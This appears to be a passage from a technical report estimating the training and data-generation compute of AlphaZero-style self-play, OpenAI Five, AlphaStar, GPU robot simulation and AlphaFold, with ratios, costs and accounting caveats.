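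If the program trains once on each position and a MuZero simulation counts as one ordinary forward pass, the calculated ratio is about 2/3 with two simulations per move and about 5 with 16. Self-play therefore doesn't require a high ratio in principle. The evidence for large games is much weaker, because the tests on full-size Go and chess used 400 simulations per move, which gives a ratio of about 130 on the same assumptions. In Go at that setting, the Gumbel version matched or exceeded ordinary MuZero. Learning reliably from two simulations also doesn't show that a program learns as well as it would with 200, since it may need more games to reach the same strength.

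### Searching old games again

MuZero's developers also found a way to get more training out of games already played. Games stored early in training contain the choices of a weak player, so re-analysis searches their positions again with the latest network and trains on the new results. According to Charles University's *NPFL139, Lecture 12*, the version of MuZero with re-analysis used fresh search results in 80% of updates and drew each state 2.0 times on average, compared with 0.1 without re-analysis.

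Twenty times as much re-use suggests a ratio twenty times lower, but the new searches are generation compute too. Danihelka and colleagues give 50 simulations per move as a setting that works well for MuZero on Atari video games. Without re-analysis, the ratio at that setting would be

50 / (3 × 0.1) ≈ 167

With it, each training example carries half of an original search, or 25 simulations, plus a new search in 80% of cases, or 40 on average:

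(25 + 40) / 3 ≈ 22

Ignoring the new searches would give 8. All three values are rough because they are based on the assumptions that every fresh target needs its own full search and that a simulation takes a third as much compute as training on an example.

Re-analysis mainly reduces the number of new games needed, which is valuable when the game is slow or the data is limited. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it as a method for re-using data and for learning offline. The effect of re-analysis on total compute depends on how many new games the old ones can replace, so a fall in the ratio doesn't establish an equal fall in compute. Re-analyzed games also contain both reusable and model-dependent data, since the stored positions remain useful but the search results need replacing as the network improves.

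### Self-play chess on eight GPUs

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess program on a single machine with eight RTX 4070 SUPER consumer graphics cards. Renting the machine for the final 2.5-day run cost $43.20, not counting development experiments. The program reached an estimated 3,251 Elo with 100,000 simulations per move, which should take under five seconds, and 1,658 with no search. These ratings come from matches against the chess program Stockfish 13 with fixed limits on its search, and are not comparable with the Elo figures for Go.

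The run produced 209 million positions and trained on each about four times. Braun estimates 100 billion simulations in self-play by assuming an average of 500 per position, which gives

R ≈ 500 / (3 × 4) ≈ 42

The limit on simulations rose from 300 to 600 during the run, so the ratio should lie between about 25 and 50. The same eight cards did both jobs, so there is no useful chip ratio to compare it with. Most of the self-play arithmetic used 8-bit integers, so a literal count of floating-point operations would miss most of it, as it does for AlphaZero.

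Several attempts to reduce search failed, including KataGo's mixture of short and full searches. Chess games are shorter than Go games, and the network was already learning to predict their results, so Braun expected less benefit from playing more of them. The short searches took 43% of the nominal search effort but produced no main training examples. They also finished early and left the GPUs with batches only partly full. Braun rejected the method for these reasons, without a match that isolated its effect on playing strength.

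In another experiment, a small predictor estimated how much search each position needed. With nearly the same total compute, the shortened searches agreed better with very deep ones, but the resulting players were 60 to 100 Elo points weaker. One explanation Braun offers is that easy positions need little search because the network already gets them right, so training on them improves it little.

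A third method stopped searches early and skipped about 14% of the simulations. This made the training cycle only 3% faster, because games and training ran at the same time and most of the skipped search had not been delaying the cycle. Braun found no measurable change in strength.

Faster search helps when training is waiting for games, but only if it produces more finished games or better targets. Each block of training in Braun's system needed 256,000 new positions, and training paused if they weren't ready. Better scheduling of work between CPUs and GPUs raised search speed by 20% in a benchmark, and more than doubled it when the machine had only 24 CPU cores. Most of these experiments used a single run or a short continuation, so they are better evidence about this system than about self-play in general.

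### A lower total and a lower ratio

The totals below use the same layer-by-layer count as the earlier AlphaGo Zero estimate. One evaluation takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ operations for the full-size Go network and about 8 × 10⁸ for Braun's final chess network.

| Program | Self-play search (operations) | Gradient updates (FLOP) | Generation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo, Go | 7.9 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 600 |
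| KataGo, Go | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 50 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9.4 × 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 375 |
| Braun's program, chess | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 42 |

In both Go and chess, the later program's ratio is about a tenth of the earlier program's, but the evidence is much better for Go. KataGo beat ELF OpenGo in direct matches, whereas nobody has played Braun's program against AlphaZero, and it remains about 400 Elo points below the top of the Stockfish scale used to rate it. Braun's program may use less compute partly because it is a weaker player.

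KataGo needed about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's total compute and about a quarter of its compute for gradient updates. Counting only gradient updates therefore leaves out most of the efficiency gain as well as most of the compute.

The ratio could also rise again. Braun's program had nearly stopped improving by the end of its run, and the changes Braun considers most promising include searching more per move and reusing old positions less. Doubling the search per move and halving the reuse would bring the program's ratio back to about 170.

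## OpenAI Five and AlphaStar: running the game on ordinary processors

Training OpenAI Five and AlphaStar took tens of thousands of processor cores just to run the games. In Go or chess, updating the board after a move takes almost no computation, so nearly all the generation compute goes into evaluating positions with the network. Dota 2 and StarCraft II are large commercial programs that must calculate many times a second where every unit moves and what it hits. They run on CPUs, and the usual compute figures for both systems leave out this computation.

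Both systems choose each action with a single forward pass and no search, so they lack the main cause of AlphaZero's high generation ratio. If the program trains on each step once, R ≈ k / (3r) gives a ratio of only 1/3 for the network alone, and anything above that must come from the simulator.

### OpenAI Five's three groups of machines

OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a game between two teams of five heroes. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, in two straight games, using a pool of 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how OpenAI, the company that built it, divided the work:

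1. CPUs ran the games at about half normal speed, because each machine could then run slightly more than twice as many at once.
2. A pool of forward-pass GPUs received the game states, ran the network on about 60 of them at a time and sent back actions.
3. A pool of optimizer GPUs collected the results and updated the weights.

Over the ten months of training, the number of CPUs running games varied between 80,000 and 172,800, the number of GPUs choosing actions between 500 and 1,440, and the number of GPUs updating the weights between 480 and 1,536. The network received about 16,000 numbers per step directly from the game program. Drawing the games on screen would have made the CPU load far higher.

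OpenAI's 2018 description of an earlier version lists 128,000 CPU cores and 256 GPUs, which together played 180 years of Dota a day. That is equivalent to each core running one game at about half of real-time speed. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) identifies the GPUs as Nvidia P100s, which peak at about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 16-bit. At the 4.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per core assumed earlier, the CPU cores had slightly more theoretical arithmetic capacity than the GPUs.

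### What 770 petaflop/s-days includes

Berner and colleagues put OpenAI Five's training compute at 770 petaflop/s-days when it beat Team OG. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the total is about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. OpenAI's public summary says the system "consumed" 800 petaflop/s-days, which suggests that the figure covers all the compute used.

The figure covers only the optimizer GPUs. Berner and colleagues multiplied the number of weight updates by the operations per update. The training software reported the operations, and its count included a little extra work such as logging. They call the optimizer's compute "a relatively small portion of the total compute budget". The optimizer GPUs, the forward-pass GPUs and the CPUs running the games each made up about 30% of the run's cost. The remaining 10% went to overhead such as machines that tested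 the program's strength.

Generating the games therefore cost twice as much as learning from them. But the forward-pass GPUs, which cost the same as the optimizers, should have done about a third as much arithmetic, or 2 × 10²² FLOP. They probably ran at much lower utilisation because they handled small groups of game states and had to wait for the games.

The figure also leaves out work that OpenAI abandoned. Over the ten months, the team changed the network or the game's rules more than twenty times and carried the old weights over each time, a process it calls surgery. When the team went back to an earlier version, the figure excluded the compute spent since that version. After the match, OpenAI trained a second program, called Rerun, from the beginning with the final settings. Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Its training took 150 petaflop/s-days (1.3 × 10²² FLOP),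 a fifth of the compute used for OpenAI Five, but only because the team had already found out what worked.

Rerun's figure holds up against a rough count. The network has 159 million parameters, and each update used 983,040 time steps with five heroes in each. About 56,000 rounds of 32 updates then give

6 × 1.59 × 10⁸ × 983,040 × 5 × 32 × 56,000 ≈ 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

The published figure is about 1.5 times higher. Part of the difference probably comes from the input layers, which apply the same weights to many units, so the parameter count understates how much computation they do.

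### Games that go stale in minutes

KataGo lowered its generation ratio by training on each position about four times. But in OpenAI's short, small-scale runs, using each sample two or three times made early training about half as fast, and using each one eight times might prevent the program from ever becoming competent.

Training also slowed significantly when the games came from a network about eight versions, or a few minutes, behind the current one. In an early design, the machines finished whole games before sending them in, and the updates computed from that old data were often useless or harmful. OpenAI ended up sending data after every 256 steps, about once a minute.

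This makes Dota a clearer example of model-dependent data than Go. DeepMind could train several new networks on AlphaGo Zero's stored games, whereas OpenAI Five's games were becoming less useful for training OpenAI Five while they were still being played. It is hard to justify classifying them as a reusable dataset and excluding the compute used to generate them for that reason.

### AlphaStar's league

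DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, in which two players build bases and armies in real time. DeepMind (2019) reports that it ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, which was enough to place it above 84% of human players. It then reached its final rank by playing against other copies of the program.

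Plain self-play works poorly in StarCraft because strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. A program that always trains against its latest version may forget how to beat an older one. DeepMind therefore trained 12 agents together in a league:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, played against themselves and against saved copies of all earlier players, with more games against those they found hard to beat.
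- Three main exploiters played against the main agents to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

By the end, the league contained almost 900 saved players. Only the three main agents played on the public server. The other nine agents in training were there to give them better opponents, so three quarters of the league's weight updates went into networks that DeepMind never intended to use. For the main agents' training, those updates also count as generation compute. They would be included in a count of all computation on the weight-updating chips, but not in a count of updates to the three finished models.

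### From 6 × 10²² to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepMind trained each agent for 44 days on 32 third-generation TPUs. In alexlyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a forum discussion of the largest training runs, the post's author turns this into a total:

12 agents × 44 days × 86,400 seconds × 32 TPUs × 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 33% ≈ 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP

A commenter there, Robi Rahman, revises the result to 6 × 10²², arguing that it confuses TPU chips with TPU boards, which hold four chips each. But the paper's description of the hardware supports the original figure. Each agent used 16 eight-core TPU devices to choose actions and a 128-core learner, equivalent to 16 more devices, to update the weights, for a total of 32. An eight-core device is a whole board, so the calculation should use the speed of a board.

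Another commenter cites an older estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁴, twelve times higher, for the version of AlphaStar that DeepMind presented in January 2019. It assumes that 600 agents each used 16 TPUs for 14 days at 50% utilisation. DeepMind's description, quoted by bit-tech, is ambiguous: "The AlphaStar league was run for 14 days, using 16 TPUs for each agent". alexlyzhov argues that the 600 were saved players that trained one after another within the same 14 days. If only one trained at a time, the total falls to 4 × 10²¹.

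That reading probably goes too far in the other direction. DeepMind also said that each agent experienced up to 200 years of play. An agent that trained for only a 600th of the 14 days, or about 34 minutes, would have needed around 3 million games running in parallel at normal speed to reach that total. Several agents must have trained at the same time for days, which puts the January version somewhere between the two figures.

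Utilisation is the weakest part of the 2.0 × 10²³ estimate. The 33% figure is a general rule of thumb for which alexlyzhov had no source at hand. Vinyals and colleagues report that each learner processed about 50,000 steps per second. With 139 million parameters and 6 FLOP per parameter per step, that is 4.2 × 10¹³ operations per second, or 0.6% of the learner's peak. This estimate must be too low, because AlphaStar applies the same weights to every unit in a list and to many points on a map. But reaching 33% would take about fifty times more arithmetic than the parameter count implies, and the real utilisation may well be below 33%.

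### AlphaStar's games in core-hours, operations and dollars

For each agent, DeepMind ran 16,000 matches at once on the equivalent of 150 processors with 28 cores, or about four matches per core. Over the whole league, that gives

12 × 150 × 28 = 50,400 cores

50,400 cores × 44 days × 24 hours ≈ 53 million core-hours

The mid-range conversion from the first section, 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per core-hour, gives 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP for the CPUs. The low and high conversions give 5 × 10²⁰ and 9 × 10²¹. The mid-range value is about 1.4% of the TPUs' total of 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP, with a range of 0.2% to 4.5%. Even the low value may be too high, since game engines do little floating-point arithmetic. If the TPUs ran at a tenth of the assumed utilisation, the mid-range share would be 14%.

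The CPUs were a much larger part of the cost. The Register (2019) prices the 384 TPU devices at $8 an hour each, or $3.2 million for 44 days. DeepMind ran the games on preemptible CPUs, spare capacity that the cloud provider can take back at any time. At an assumed 2 cents per core-hour, the games cost about $1.1 million, a quarter of the combined bill. At an assumed 10 cents for ordinary cloud cores, they would have cost $5.3 million, more than the TPUs. The one-quarter share compares discounted CPUs with full-price TPUs, so it is too low if DeepMind's TPUs were also discounted.

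OpenAI's Rerun used almost the same number of cores, so the two systems are easy to compare. The table assumes that Rerun's 51,200 CPUs ran for all 55 days between its start and end dates and that each was a full core. Cloud providers often rent out half-cores as "CPUs", and if Rerun used those, its core-hours would be half the figure in the table.

| | OpenAI Five (Rerun) | AlphaStar league |
|---|---|---|
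| CPU cores running games | 51,200 | 50,400 |
| Accelerators choosing actions | 512 GPUs | 192 eight-core TPU devices |
| Accelerators updating weights | 512 GPUs | equivalent of 192 eight-core TPU devices |
| Core-hours | 68 million | 53 million |
| CPU operations, mid-range | 3.5 × 10²¹ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
| Gradient updates (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²³ at 33% utilisation |

With the forward passes included, Rerun's generation ratio is about 0.6 in operations. OpenAI's cost split for the main run gives a ratio of 2. AlphaStar's ratio in operations is harder to estimate. Its learners used each stretch of play twice, and the part of the network that chooses actions has only 55 million parameters, so the agents' own forward passes took little compute relative to the updates. Yet DeepMind used half the TPUs to choose actions, so the ratio in chip-hours is 1 before counting any CPUs.

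OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both have ratios far below AlphaZero's, which is several hundred. Counting only gradient updates therefore causes a fairly small error in the estimated number of operations, but a large error in estimates of the project's cost or the number of machines it needed.

### Physics simulation on GPUs

Dota 2's rules take up hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and two games running side by side soon run different parts of it. GPUs are bad at this kind of work. They are fast when thousands of calculations follow the same steps on different numbers, as in neural networks. Robot simulation fits this pattern better, because the same equations of motion apply to every joint and a training program can simulate thousands of copies of one robot at once.

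Isaac Gym, which the chip maker Nvidia released in 2021, moved this kind of simulation onto the GPU. A CPU simulator has to send every robot's state to the GPU at each step and get the chosen actions back. Isaac Gym runs both the physics and the neural network on the GPU and passes data directly between them. Its developers reported training 100 to 1,000 times faster than with a CPU simulator and a GPU for the network. Nvidia has since replaced it with Isaac Lab. MuJoCo Playground (2025), an open-source alternative, can train controllers for walking robots and robotic hands in minutes on one GPU.

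In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained walking controllers for humanoid robots in 15 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The card can perform at most about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations in that time at its full 16-bit speed. Rerun's gradient updates alone took about 40,000 times as many. The tasks are very different, so the comparison is a poor measure of efficiency, but it shows how small a complete training run can be when the simulator is fast.

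Moving simulation from CPUs to GPUs also changes what an outside observer could measure. A monitoring scheme that adds up activity on AI accelerators would have missed all 53 million of AlphaStar's CPU core-hours. It would count all of a GPU simulator's activity, but mixed with the network's training on the same chips. If a robotics run spends 80% of its GPU time on physics and 20% on the network, its recorded GPU-hours are five times what the network needed. A developer who switches from a CPU simulator could therefore appear to use more compute while spending less money.

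Converting those GPU-hours into FLOP again raises the problem of number formats. Physics simulators mostly calculate in 32-bit on the GPU's general-purpose circuits, while compute estimates usually use the peak speed of special circuits for 16-bit matrix multiplication. Multiplying the hours by that peak and a typical utilisation for network training would overcount the simulator's operations. Measuring only the activity of the matrix circuits would miss nearly all of the physics.

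Dota 2 and StarCraft II still run on CPUs, as do most programs that nobody wrote with GPUs in mind, including much quantum-chemistry software.

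## AlphaFold: sequence-alignment search and self-generated training structures

Preparing the training data for AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, took far more machine-hours than training the network. An open reproduction needed more than four million hours of database searches, compared with about 50,000 GPU-hours of training. Counted in computing operations, however, the searches probably amount to less than a tenth of the training. After training, each prediction normally starts with another search. AlphaFold 2 also learned from about 350,000 structures that an earlier version of the network had predicted.

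### Why related sequences reveal a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, and biologists call each one in the chain a residue. Reading a protein's sequence is easy, but measuring its shape can take months or years of laboratory work. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that biologists had determined the structures of around 100,000 unique proteins but knew billions of sequences.

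The sequences contain evidence about shape because related proteins usually keep the same fold while their residues change. Suppose residues 20 and 85 touch in the folded protein, with residue 20 positively charged and residue 85 negatively charged. A mutation that makes residue 20 negative would push them apart and might stop the protein from working. A second mutation that makes residue 85 positive would repair the damage. In a table of thousands of related sequences, columns 20 and 85 will therefore tend to change together. Each such pair suggests that two residues are close in space, and enough pairs narrow down the shape.

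This table is a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), with one protein per row and matching residues in the same column. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2023) explain in *OpenProteinSet* that biologists have looked for such correlations for more than two decades, but at first had too few sequences. The rows also have to differ, since a thousand nearly identical sequences contain few changes to compare.

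AlphaFold 2 depends heavily on these tables. In 2020 it won CASP14, a blind test on newly measured structures, with a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. But its accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) conclude in *OpenFold* that AlphaFold 2 generally learns how alignments, rather than single sequences, relate to structures. So some of the work of predicting a structure happens in the search, before the network runs.

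### How the search works

AlphaFold 2 uses two search programs, JackHMMER and HHblits. Both can find distant relatives by searching in rounds:

1. The program turns the protein into a profile, a table that scores each of the 20 amino acids at each position.
2. It compares the profile with the entries in a database and keeps the good matches.
3. It builds a new profile from the matches and searches again, which can find relatives too distant to match the original protein.

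JackHMMER compares the profile with individual sequences. HHblits compares it with profiles of whole protein families, which must be prepared in advance. The largest database, BFD, groups 2.2 billion sequences into 66 million families. Many of the sequences come from DNA in soil and seawater samples. For each protein, the network receives three alignments and sometimes templates, which are the known structures of a few related proteins.

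Jumper and colleagues repeated the CASP14 predictions without the environmental databases BFD and MGnify. Accuracy on a 100-point scale fell by 0.4 points without BFD, by 0.7 without MGnify, and by 6.1 without both. It hardly changed for most proteins but fell by more than 20 points for a few. Much of the search effort therefore benefits a small number of proteins, which are hard to identify before searching.

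### Four million hours for the training set

DeepMind did not release the alignments it trained on, so researchers at Columbia, Harvard and other institutions computed their own. Their collection, OpenProteinSet, includes three alignments for each of about 140,000 protein chains with experimentally measured structures. The researchers made roughly 16 million more alignments from Uniclust30, a database that groups similar proteins into clusters, by searching it once with each cluster.

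Most of these alignments were needed only to find which proteins overlapped, so that the researchers could choose a varied training set. They repeatedly removed the protein that appeared in the most other alignments, until each remaining protein appeared only in its own. After also removing proteins of unsuitable length and alignments with fewer than 200 sequences, they had 270,262 alignments left, or 1.7% of the 16 million.

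Ahdritz and colleagues put the total at more than four million hours of computation, or about 15 minutes per alignment. Searching the largest databases for a single protein can take several hours. The search programs run on CPUs. The paper doesn't specify how many cores they used at once, so the calculations below assume one.

The alignments can be reused. OpenProteinSet has been public since June 2022, and anyone can train on it without repeating the search. But at least two groups spent compute generating nearly the same data, because DeepMind did not release the first version.

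### Training on predicted structures

DeepMind enlarged its training set with AlphaFold 2's own predictions, a method called self-distillation. It trained a network on experimental structures, then used that network to predict the structures of 355,993 Uniclust30 sequences from their full alignments. After filtering out low-confidence predictions, it trained a new network from scratch, with 75% of examples drawn from the predictions and 25% from experiments.

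The new network can learn from these predictions because it has to reproduce them with less information than the first network had. It receives only a random piece of each protein and a thinned-out version of the full alignment that the first network used. Jumper and colleagues report that this self-distillation improved accuracy considerably. The evidence from OpenFold, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 2, is only indirect. Its final version scored 0.907 on a standard accuracy measure, while 15 runs trained without predicted structures averaged 0.866. But those runs had less than a seventh as many training steps, so the difference can't all come from self-distillation.

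Making the predictions took little compute. By default, AlphaFold 2 runs each protein through the network and then feeds the result back three times, as Mirdita, Schütze and colleagues (2022), in *ColabFold*, explain, for four forward passes in total. The main training stage used about 10 million examples, each equivalent to three forward passes, so

(355,993 × 4) / (10 million × 3) ≈ 0.05

The ratio is low because DeepMind used each predicted structure in training about 21 times on average. The estimate is somewhat too low, since the training examples were pieces of 256 residues and many of the predicted proteins were probably longer. Predicting 384 residues takes 1.8 times as long as predicting 256, which would raise the ratio to about 0.09.

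The first network accounts for much more compute. If DeepMind trained it for as long as the final one, it doubled the compute spent on gradient updates, although its only purpose was to produce data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would include this compute because the network served as a teacher model. A rule that exempts reusable data would exclude it, because the network's predictions can be reused. The OpenFold researchers trained on structures they predicted with AlphaFold 2's published weights, because training their own first network would have cost too much.

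### Comparing the search with weight training

DeepMind trained the network on 128 third-generation TPU cores for about a week, followed by four days of fine-tuning on longer pieces. That is 16 of the eight-core devices used for AlphaStar. With the same peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 40%,

16 devices × 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 950,400 seconds × 40% ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

The utilisation may be much lower. OpenFold has the same architecture and was trained on a similar number of examples, but its training took about 50,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s. At the A100's 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, those GPUs could have performed 5.6 × 10²² operations. If OpenFold needed only the 2.6 × 10²¹ estimated for AlphaFold 2, its utilisation would have been about 5%. Either OpenFold used its chips inefficiently or the estimate for AlphaFold 2 is too high. The estimate also covers only one of the five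 versions of the final network that DeepMind trained.

| Work | Reported amount | Rough operations | Relative to final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignments for the training set (OpenProteinSet) | over 4 million hours | 2 × 10²⁰ | 0.08 |
| Predicting structures for self-distillation | 355,993 proteins | 1–2 × 10²⁰ | 0.05–0.09 |
| Training the first network | same schedule assumed | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 1 |
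| Training the final network | 11 days on 128 TPU cores | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 1 |

The search figure uses the mid-range conversion of 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per core-hour. Using the low and high conversions instead, the search would be 1% to 26% of the compute of the final training.

The search probably cost more money than the training. *GPU-accelerated homology search with MMseqs2* (Kallenborn, Chacon and colleagues, 2025) lists a 128-core cloud machine at $6.57 an hour, or about 5 cents per core-hour. At that price, four million core-hours would cost about $205,000. The final training would have cost about $34,000 at the $8 per device-hour that The Register used for AlphaStar, and OpenFold's 50,000 GPU-hours would cost $100,000 at an assumed $2 each. By these estimates, the search cost two to six times as much as the training, although it used about a thirteenth as many operations.

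Alignment search for later predictions has no fixed total. DeepMind and its partners have published hundreds of millions of predicted structures. At OpenProteinSet's average of 15 minutes per alignment, 100 million alignments would take 25 million hours, six times as long as the alignments for the training set took.

### Why the search has no clear FLOP count

Most of the work in a sensitive search is filling in a large table of scores. Kallenborn and colleagues give the rule for one cell:

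M[i, j] = max(M[i − 1, j − 1] + Q[i, sⱼ], 0)

Q is the profile's score for placing the database protein's residue j at position i of the query. The program adds Q to the score of the preceding pair of residues, resets the sum to zero if it is negative, and keeps the highest score so far. Each cell therefore takes one addition and two comparisons.

As in AlphaZero's self-play, whether these operations count as FLOP depends on the number format. The search program MMseqs2 uses 8-bit integers for this step on CPUs, and 16-bit floating-point numbers or 16-bit integers on GPUs. The same search can therefore count as zero FLOP on one machine and trillions on another. A 2022 version of UniRef90, one of the databases JackHMMER searches, contains about 4.9 × 10¹⁰ residues. Scoring a 300-residue protein against all of them fills 1.5 × 10¹³ cells, which takes 4.4 × 10¹³ operations if comparisons count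 and 1.5 × 10¹³ if only additions count.

Other search methods do even less arithmetic. MMseqs2's usual method on CPUs looks up short matching fragments in an index and runs the full comparison only on promising candidates. Researchers in this field usually report speed in cell updates per second, which can't be compared with FLOP/s and doesn't apply to index lookups.

### Measured speed-ups

ColabFold, a free version of AlphaFold 2, replaces JackHMMER and HHblits with MMseqs2 and searches 40 to 60 times faster. Mirdita and colleagues gave each method a single CPU core on the same type of server and averaged five runs. Complete predictions were only about five times faster, because the network still had to run.

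The researchers compared the accuracy of ColabFold and AlphaFold 2 on all 65 CASP14 targets, which contain 91 separately scored parts. They used the TM-score, which rates the match between two shapes from 0 to 1. ColabFold averaged 0.887 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.888. On the 20 free-modelling targets, which have no close relative of known structure, ColabFold scored 0.826 and AlphaFold 2 scored 0.79, but the researchers had used those targets to tune the search. If both averages are over parts, the remaining targets average about 0.91 for ColabFold and 0.93 for AlphaFold 2. The faster search may not have caused this gap, because AlphaFold 2 could use templates in the test and ColabFold could not.

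The search took 113 minutes on a 24-core processor for a microbe's full set of 1,762 proteins, or about 1.5 core-minutes per protein. The network needed a similar amount of GPU time, 94 seconds per protein.

The GPU version of MMseqs2 is faster still. Kallenborn and colleagues found that it searched 30 million sequences on one L40S GPU 177 times as fast as JackHMMER did on 128 CPU cores, with the programs adjusted to find related sequences about equally well in a single round. After three rounds, JackHMMER was slightly more sensitive, at 0.685 against 0.669 on their measure.

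They also timed complete predictions for the 20 free-modelling targets, without templates. ColabFold with GPU search was 31.8 times faster than the original AlphaFold 2 pipeline, and each method had an average TM-score of about 0.70. ColabFold's developers had tuned on these same targets, so the result is weak evidence that accuracy stays equal on other proteins.

The factor of 31.8 also doesn't come from the search alone. Searching took 83% of the original running time, so making it 176 times faster leaves

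17% + 83% / 176 ≈ 17.5%

of that time, a speed-up of less than six. The network stage must have become about six times faster as well, probably because ColabFold avoids preparing the program again for each of AlphaFold 2's five networks. With both changes, searching takes only 14.7% of the running time.

A developer who built OpenProteinSet today with MMseqs2 could report a much lower generation ratio for similar data. But these benchmarks used the faster alignments only as input to a network that had already been trained, so they don't show that a network trained on those alignments would be equally good.

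### AlphaFold 3 and repeated predictions

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA, drugs and other molecules. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) describes a network that processes each alignment with four small blocks, compared with 48 in AlphaFold 2. This saves compute in the network, but AlphaFold 3 still has to search the databases, and its predictions are still less accurate for proteins with few known relatives. Open models of similar design, including Boltz-2 (2025) and OpenFold3, also take alignments as input.

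AlphaFold 3 was also trained on predicted structures. It builds a structure by starting from random positions and removing the noise step by step, and early versions tended to produce compact shapes for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. DeepMind greatly reduced this problem by adding training data from AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for groups of proteins, which usually predicts long, loose loops for such parts. The "compute causal graph" in *Keep the Future Human* would therefore link AlphaFold 3's training to AlphaFold-Multimer and the searches behind its predictions.

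AlphaFold 3 also benefits from search at use time, by making many predictions and picking the best. The standard setting uses five random starting points and generates five structures from each. For antibodies bound to their targets, the top-ranked prediction kept improving up to 1,000 starting points, which takes 200 times as many network runs. Abramson and colleagues saw no comparable gain for other kinds of molecules. The alignments don't need to change between runs, so at 1,000 starting points the network uses much more compute than the database search.

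### Replacing the search with pre-training

Meta's ESMFold predicts a structure from a single sequence, using the output of a protein language model instead of an alignment. The language model is trained to predict hidden residues in millions of protein sequences. To do this well, it has to learn which residues tend to change together, so its weights store information that AlphaFold 2 gets by searching a database.

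This information has to come from training. ESMFold's language model has about 3 billion parameters. If it trained on 10¹² residues, an assumed round number, the usual formula gives

6 × 3 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 1.8 × 10²² FLOP

This is about seven times the estimate for AlphaFold 2's final training, and about 90 times the estimate for the searches in OpenProteinSet. All of it is gradient-update compute, so a narrow count would rank ESMFold well above AlphaFold 2, partly because ESMFold replaces work that the count leaves out. The difference would also matter under rules that set a separate compute threshold for models trained on biological sequences.

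Once trained, the language model takes little compute to run. A protein of 300 residues needs 2 × 3 × 10⁹ × 300 = 1.8 × 10¹² FLOP, about a twenty-fourth of the operations in the UniRef90 comparison above. Whether pre-training saves money overall depends on the number of predictions and the speed of the search that the model replaces. At 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, the 1.8 × 10²² FLOP of pre-training would cost about $80,000 on A100s. ColabFold's search for the microbe's proteins cost about 0.13 cents per protein at 5 cents per core-hour, so recovering the pre-training cost would take roughly 60 million predictions. With a search fifty times slower, close to AlphaFold 2's original one, it would take about 1.2 million. This comparison ignores differences in the rest of the network and assigns the whole cost of pre-training to structure prediction, although the same language model has other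 uses.

Ahdritz and colleagues report that predictors based on language models did significantly worse than those based on AlphaFold 2 on the difficult targets of the 2022 CASP round, and Kallenborn and colleagues still described alignment-based methods as the most accurate in 2025. Like alignment-based methods, language models do worse on proteins with few relatives, probably because their training data contains few related sequences, though in some cases they are slightly less sensitive to this shortage.

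Alignment search can also be combined with protein language models. MSA Transformer, a language model trained on 26 million alignments instead of single sequences, did better than conventional protein language models on tasks such as protein design, with fewer parameters. Searching for related sequences evidently replaced some of what a larger network would have had to learn. *DeepFold-PLM* (2025) uses a language model to find related sequences faster and still gives the structure predictor an alignment.

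Other developers still build models that don't use alignments. The review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) describes SimpleFold, a recent model from Apple that predicts structures without alignments and has a simpler architecture than AlphaFold. For individual proteins, *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* (2024) recommends AlphaFold 2 and putting more effort into the alignment. It describes language models as the better choice when no alignment exists or the number of proteins is very large.

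## Open Molecules 2025 and BioEmu: simulation as a source of training data

Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), a public collection of simulated molecules from Meta and its academic partners, took 6.6 billion core-hours to calculate. That is about 125 times the processor time AlphaStar's league used to run StarCraft. It probably took 10 to 100 times as many operations as training the larger models in UMA, Meta's family of chemistry models. OpenAI Five's games became outdated as training data within minutes, but OMol25's results stay correct, and at least 20 models have already been trained on them. People commonly argue against adding the simulation to any one model's compute because many models share the data and because the trained models make later simulations unnecessary.

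### Why chemists train models to imitate simulations

To predict how a drug binds to a protein or how a battery fluid breaks down, a chemist needs the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. Quantum mechanics gives both in principle, but its equations involve the positions of all the electrons at once. Density functional theory (DFT) works with the electron density instead, meaning how much electron charge there is at each point in space:

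1. The program guesses a density.
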